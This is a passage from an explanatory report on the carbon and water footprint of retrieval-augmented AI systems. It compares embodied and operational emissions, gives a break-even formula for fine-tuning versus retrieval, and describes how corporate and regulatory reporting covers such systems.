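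The same figures can help an operator decide whether to store a passage's KV cache on a drive. In the chatbot tested by Guo and colleagues, the cache for one 320-token passage would take up 42 megabytes. Manufacturing that much drive space emits 1.3 to 6.7 grams of CO₂e. Processing the passage again uses about 9 joules, which emits about 1 milligram of CO₂e. Over a four-year life, the space has to avoid one such recalculation every 5 to 28 hours to offset the emissions from its manufacture. On a cleaner grid, it has to avoid them more often, because each one would have emitted less carbon.

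Traffic makes an even larger difference. With 1,000 searches a day for four years, manufacturing the memory that holds the graph index adds about 7 milligrams per search, as much as the electricity for reading five passages does. At 100 searches per second, it adds less than a thousandth of a milligram.

If the index needs a server of its own, the hardware can account for most of the total emissions. *Life Cycle Analysis for Emissions of Scientific Computing Centres* puts the embodied emissions of a server with a half-terabyte drive at 1,200 kilograms. At 1,000 questions a day, that is 0.8 grams per question, more than 100 times the 7.6 milligrams from the energy the GPU uses to read the passages. Sharing a server with other services avoids most of this.

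Researchers disagree about whether embodied emissions are a large or small part of the total, partly because they study different machines. GPUs draw so much power that electricity usually causes most of their emissions. In *To Store or To Regenerate?* (2026), a model of the cost of keeping AI-generated content, manufacturing adds about 16% to a GPU's operating emissions when the electricity has a carbon intensity of 300 grams per kilowatt-hour. *Energy-Aware Workflow Execution* (2025) describes an assessment of a Dell server without GPUs, in which manufacturing and four years of electricity caused about equal emissions. Solid-state drives accounted for almost 80% of the manufacturing emissions. A server that holds a large datastore on drives is more like the Dell server than like a GPU server.

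Embodied emissions also make up a larger share of total emissions as electricity gets cleaner. *Life Cycle Analysis for Emissions of Scientific Computing Centres* found that they account for most of the total in regions with low-carbon power, where the choice between a large and a small drive can change a server's total by up to 60%. Clean electricity therefore reduces the emissions from reading retrieved passages but does little to reduce those from storing them.

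### Water

Data centres often evaporate water to cool their equipment because this takes less electricity than cooling with air alone. Elsworth and colleagues calculate water use by multiplying the energy used by the computing equipment by 1.15 litres per kilowatt-hour, Google's average. At that rate, with GPU energy scaled up to the whole server, the five passages in *RAGMark* add about 0.04 millilitres of water per question, less than a drop, or about 39,000 litres per billion questions.

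Microsoft estimates that a typical query uses between 0 and 0.067 millilitres of water for cooling. The lower end is for data centres that cool without water. Mistral's estimate of 45 millilitres is more than 170 times Google's, but it comes from a life-cycle assessment, which can also include the water needed to extract materials and manufacture equipment. Google's estimate covers only cooling at its data centres and excludes the water used by power stations and chip factories.

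A litre of water also matters more in a dry region than in a wet one. Google says new data centres in areas with high water stress will use air cooling during normal operation. Air cooling saves local water but tends to use more electricity, so the same lookup may cause higher emissions there.

### Work that can wait for clean power

The carbon intensity of electricity varies by place and hour. Patterson and colleagues found that it differed by a factor of 5 to 10 between data centres, even within one country and one company. At Google's site in Iowa in 2020, the local grid averaged 478 grams per kilowatt-hour. After subtracting the clean energy Google bought on the same grid in the same hour, the figure fell to 80, partly because strong night winds powered its wind farms.

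Developers can schedule training, fine-tuning and indexing for places and hours with cleaner electricity, but a live lookup has to run when the user asks. An operator can send the question to a cleaner region, though that region needs its own copy of the index, which takes up more memory and draws power all day. Developers can also delay some retrieval, such as an overnight job that checks thousands of documents.

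This difference favours fine-tuning. The break-even volume calculated earlier was in energy, but it can also be in emissions:

$$Q^{*}_{\text{carbon}} = \frac{(E_{\text{tune}} - E_{\text{index}})\, I_{\text{prep}}}{(e_R - e_T)\, I_{\text{live}}}$$

Here $I_{\text{prep}}$ is the carbon intensity of the electricity used for preparation and $I_{\text{live}}$ that of the electricity used for answers. If the intensity is 80 grams per kilowatt-hour for preparation and 400 for answers, the break-even volume falls to a fifth, from 1.03 million questions to about 206,000 for the 19.5-kilowatt-hour fine-tuning job. If text changes every hour, however, preparation for either route can't be delayed for long to use cleaner power.

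### Whether retrieval lowers total emissions

The environmental case for retrieval is strongest when information changes often and traffic is modest. For a service that answers 10,000 questions a day and whose text changes daily, repeating the 19.5-kilowatt-hour job each day would emit 7.8 kilograms a day at 400 grams per kilowatt-hour. Reading five retrieved passages for every question would emit about 76 grams a day, based on the *RAGMark* figures. Retrieval can also let a smaller model replace a larger one, and a correct answer may save the user a longer search elsewhere.

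The case against retrieval is that it uses extra energy for every answer, and a large index draws power even when idle. Better or cheaper answers may also lead people to ask more questions, which economists call a rebound effect. Use would have to grow more than sixfold to cancel the 84% saving from the smaller model in the Polish Wikipedia test. The number of questions may be unlikely to grow that much where people already use such a system heavily, but energy per question can also grow, as it does with search agents.

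Oviedo and colleagues estimate that a billion ordinary queries a day use 0.73 gigawatt-hours. If a tenth of them become long reasoning or agent tasks, the total rises to 1.7 gigawatt-hours. Efficiency improvements that are available or nearly available would reduce this to about 0.8. The researchers, all Microsoft employees, expect such improvements to moderate the growth, as earlier improvements did for data centres. A 1999 forecast predicted that the internet would use half of US electricity by 2010, but data centres peaked at around 2%.

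Koomey (2026) is more cautious. In *A short framing article about energy use and AI, just released*, which presents an article he wrote with Eric Masanet, he argues that nobody can know in advance whether AI's wider effects will raise or lower long-term energy use. He recommends measuring energy use before and after organisations introduce AI systems. For retrieval, such a study would have to count users' questions and the system's searches, as well as measure the energy per answer.

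### What companies have to report

Disclosure rules barely cover retrieval. The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires providers of general-purpose models to document a model's known or estimated energy consumption. The requirement applies to the model and does not mention datastores or lookups, so it appears not to cover the energy another company uses to retrieve its own documents for that model.

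Corporate climate reporting covers more of the system, at least in principle. It divides emissions into Scope 1 (direct emissions), Scope 2 (purchased electricity and heat) and Scope 3 (everything else in the supply chain). If a company searches an index on its own servers and sends the results to a rented model, emissions from the search fall under Scope 2 and emissions from running the model fall under Scope 3. The company may then count the search only as part of its total electricity use.

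Llopis (2026), in *Accounting for AI Inference in Corporate GHG Inventories*, argues that purchased AI services clearly fall under Scope 3 in the EU's Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive, but that no standard method exists for counting their emissions. Companies either leave them out or multiply their spending by an average for the whole technology sector. He estimates that the spending method overstates emissions by a factor of 10 to 40. Spending is an especially poor measure of emissions for RAG, because token prices overstate the energy needed to read passages relative to the energy needed to write answers.

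According to Kim, Yoo and Chung, the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, the main standard for corporate carbon accounting, has no specific rules for AI. Some guidance is starting to appear, however. A 2025 technical report from the International Organization for Standardization, TR 20226, lists indicators for an AI system's whole life cycle, including computing load, resource use and disposal. For a retrieval-augmented system, a useful report would also need to include the number of lookups, the number of retrieved tokens, and the energy used by the machines that hold the index.
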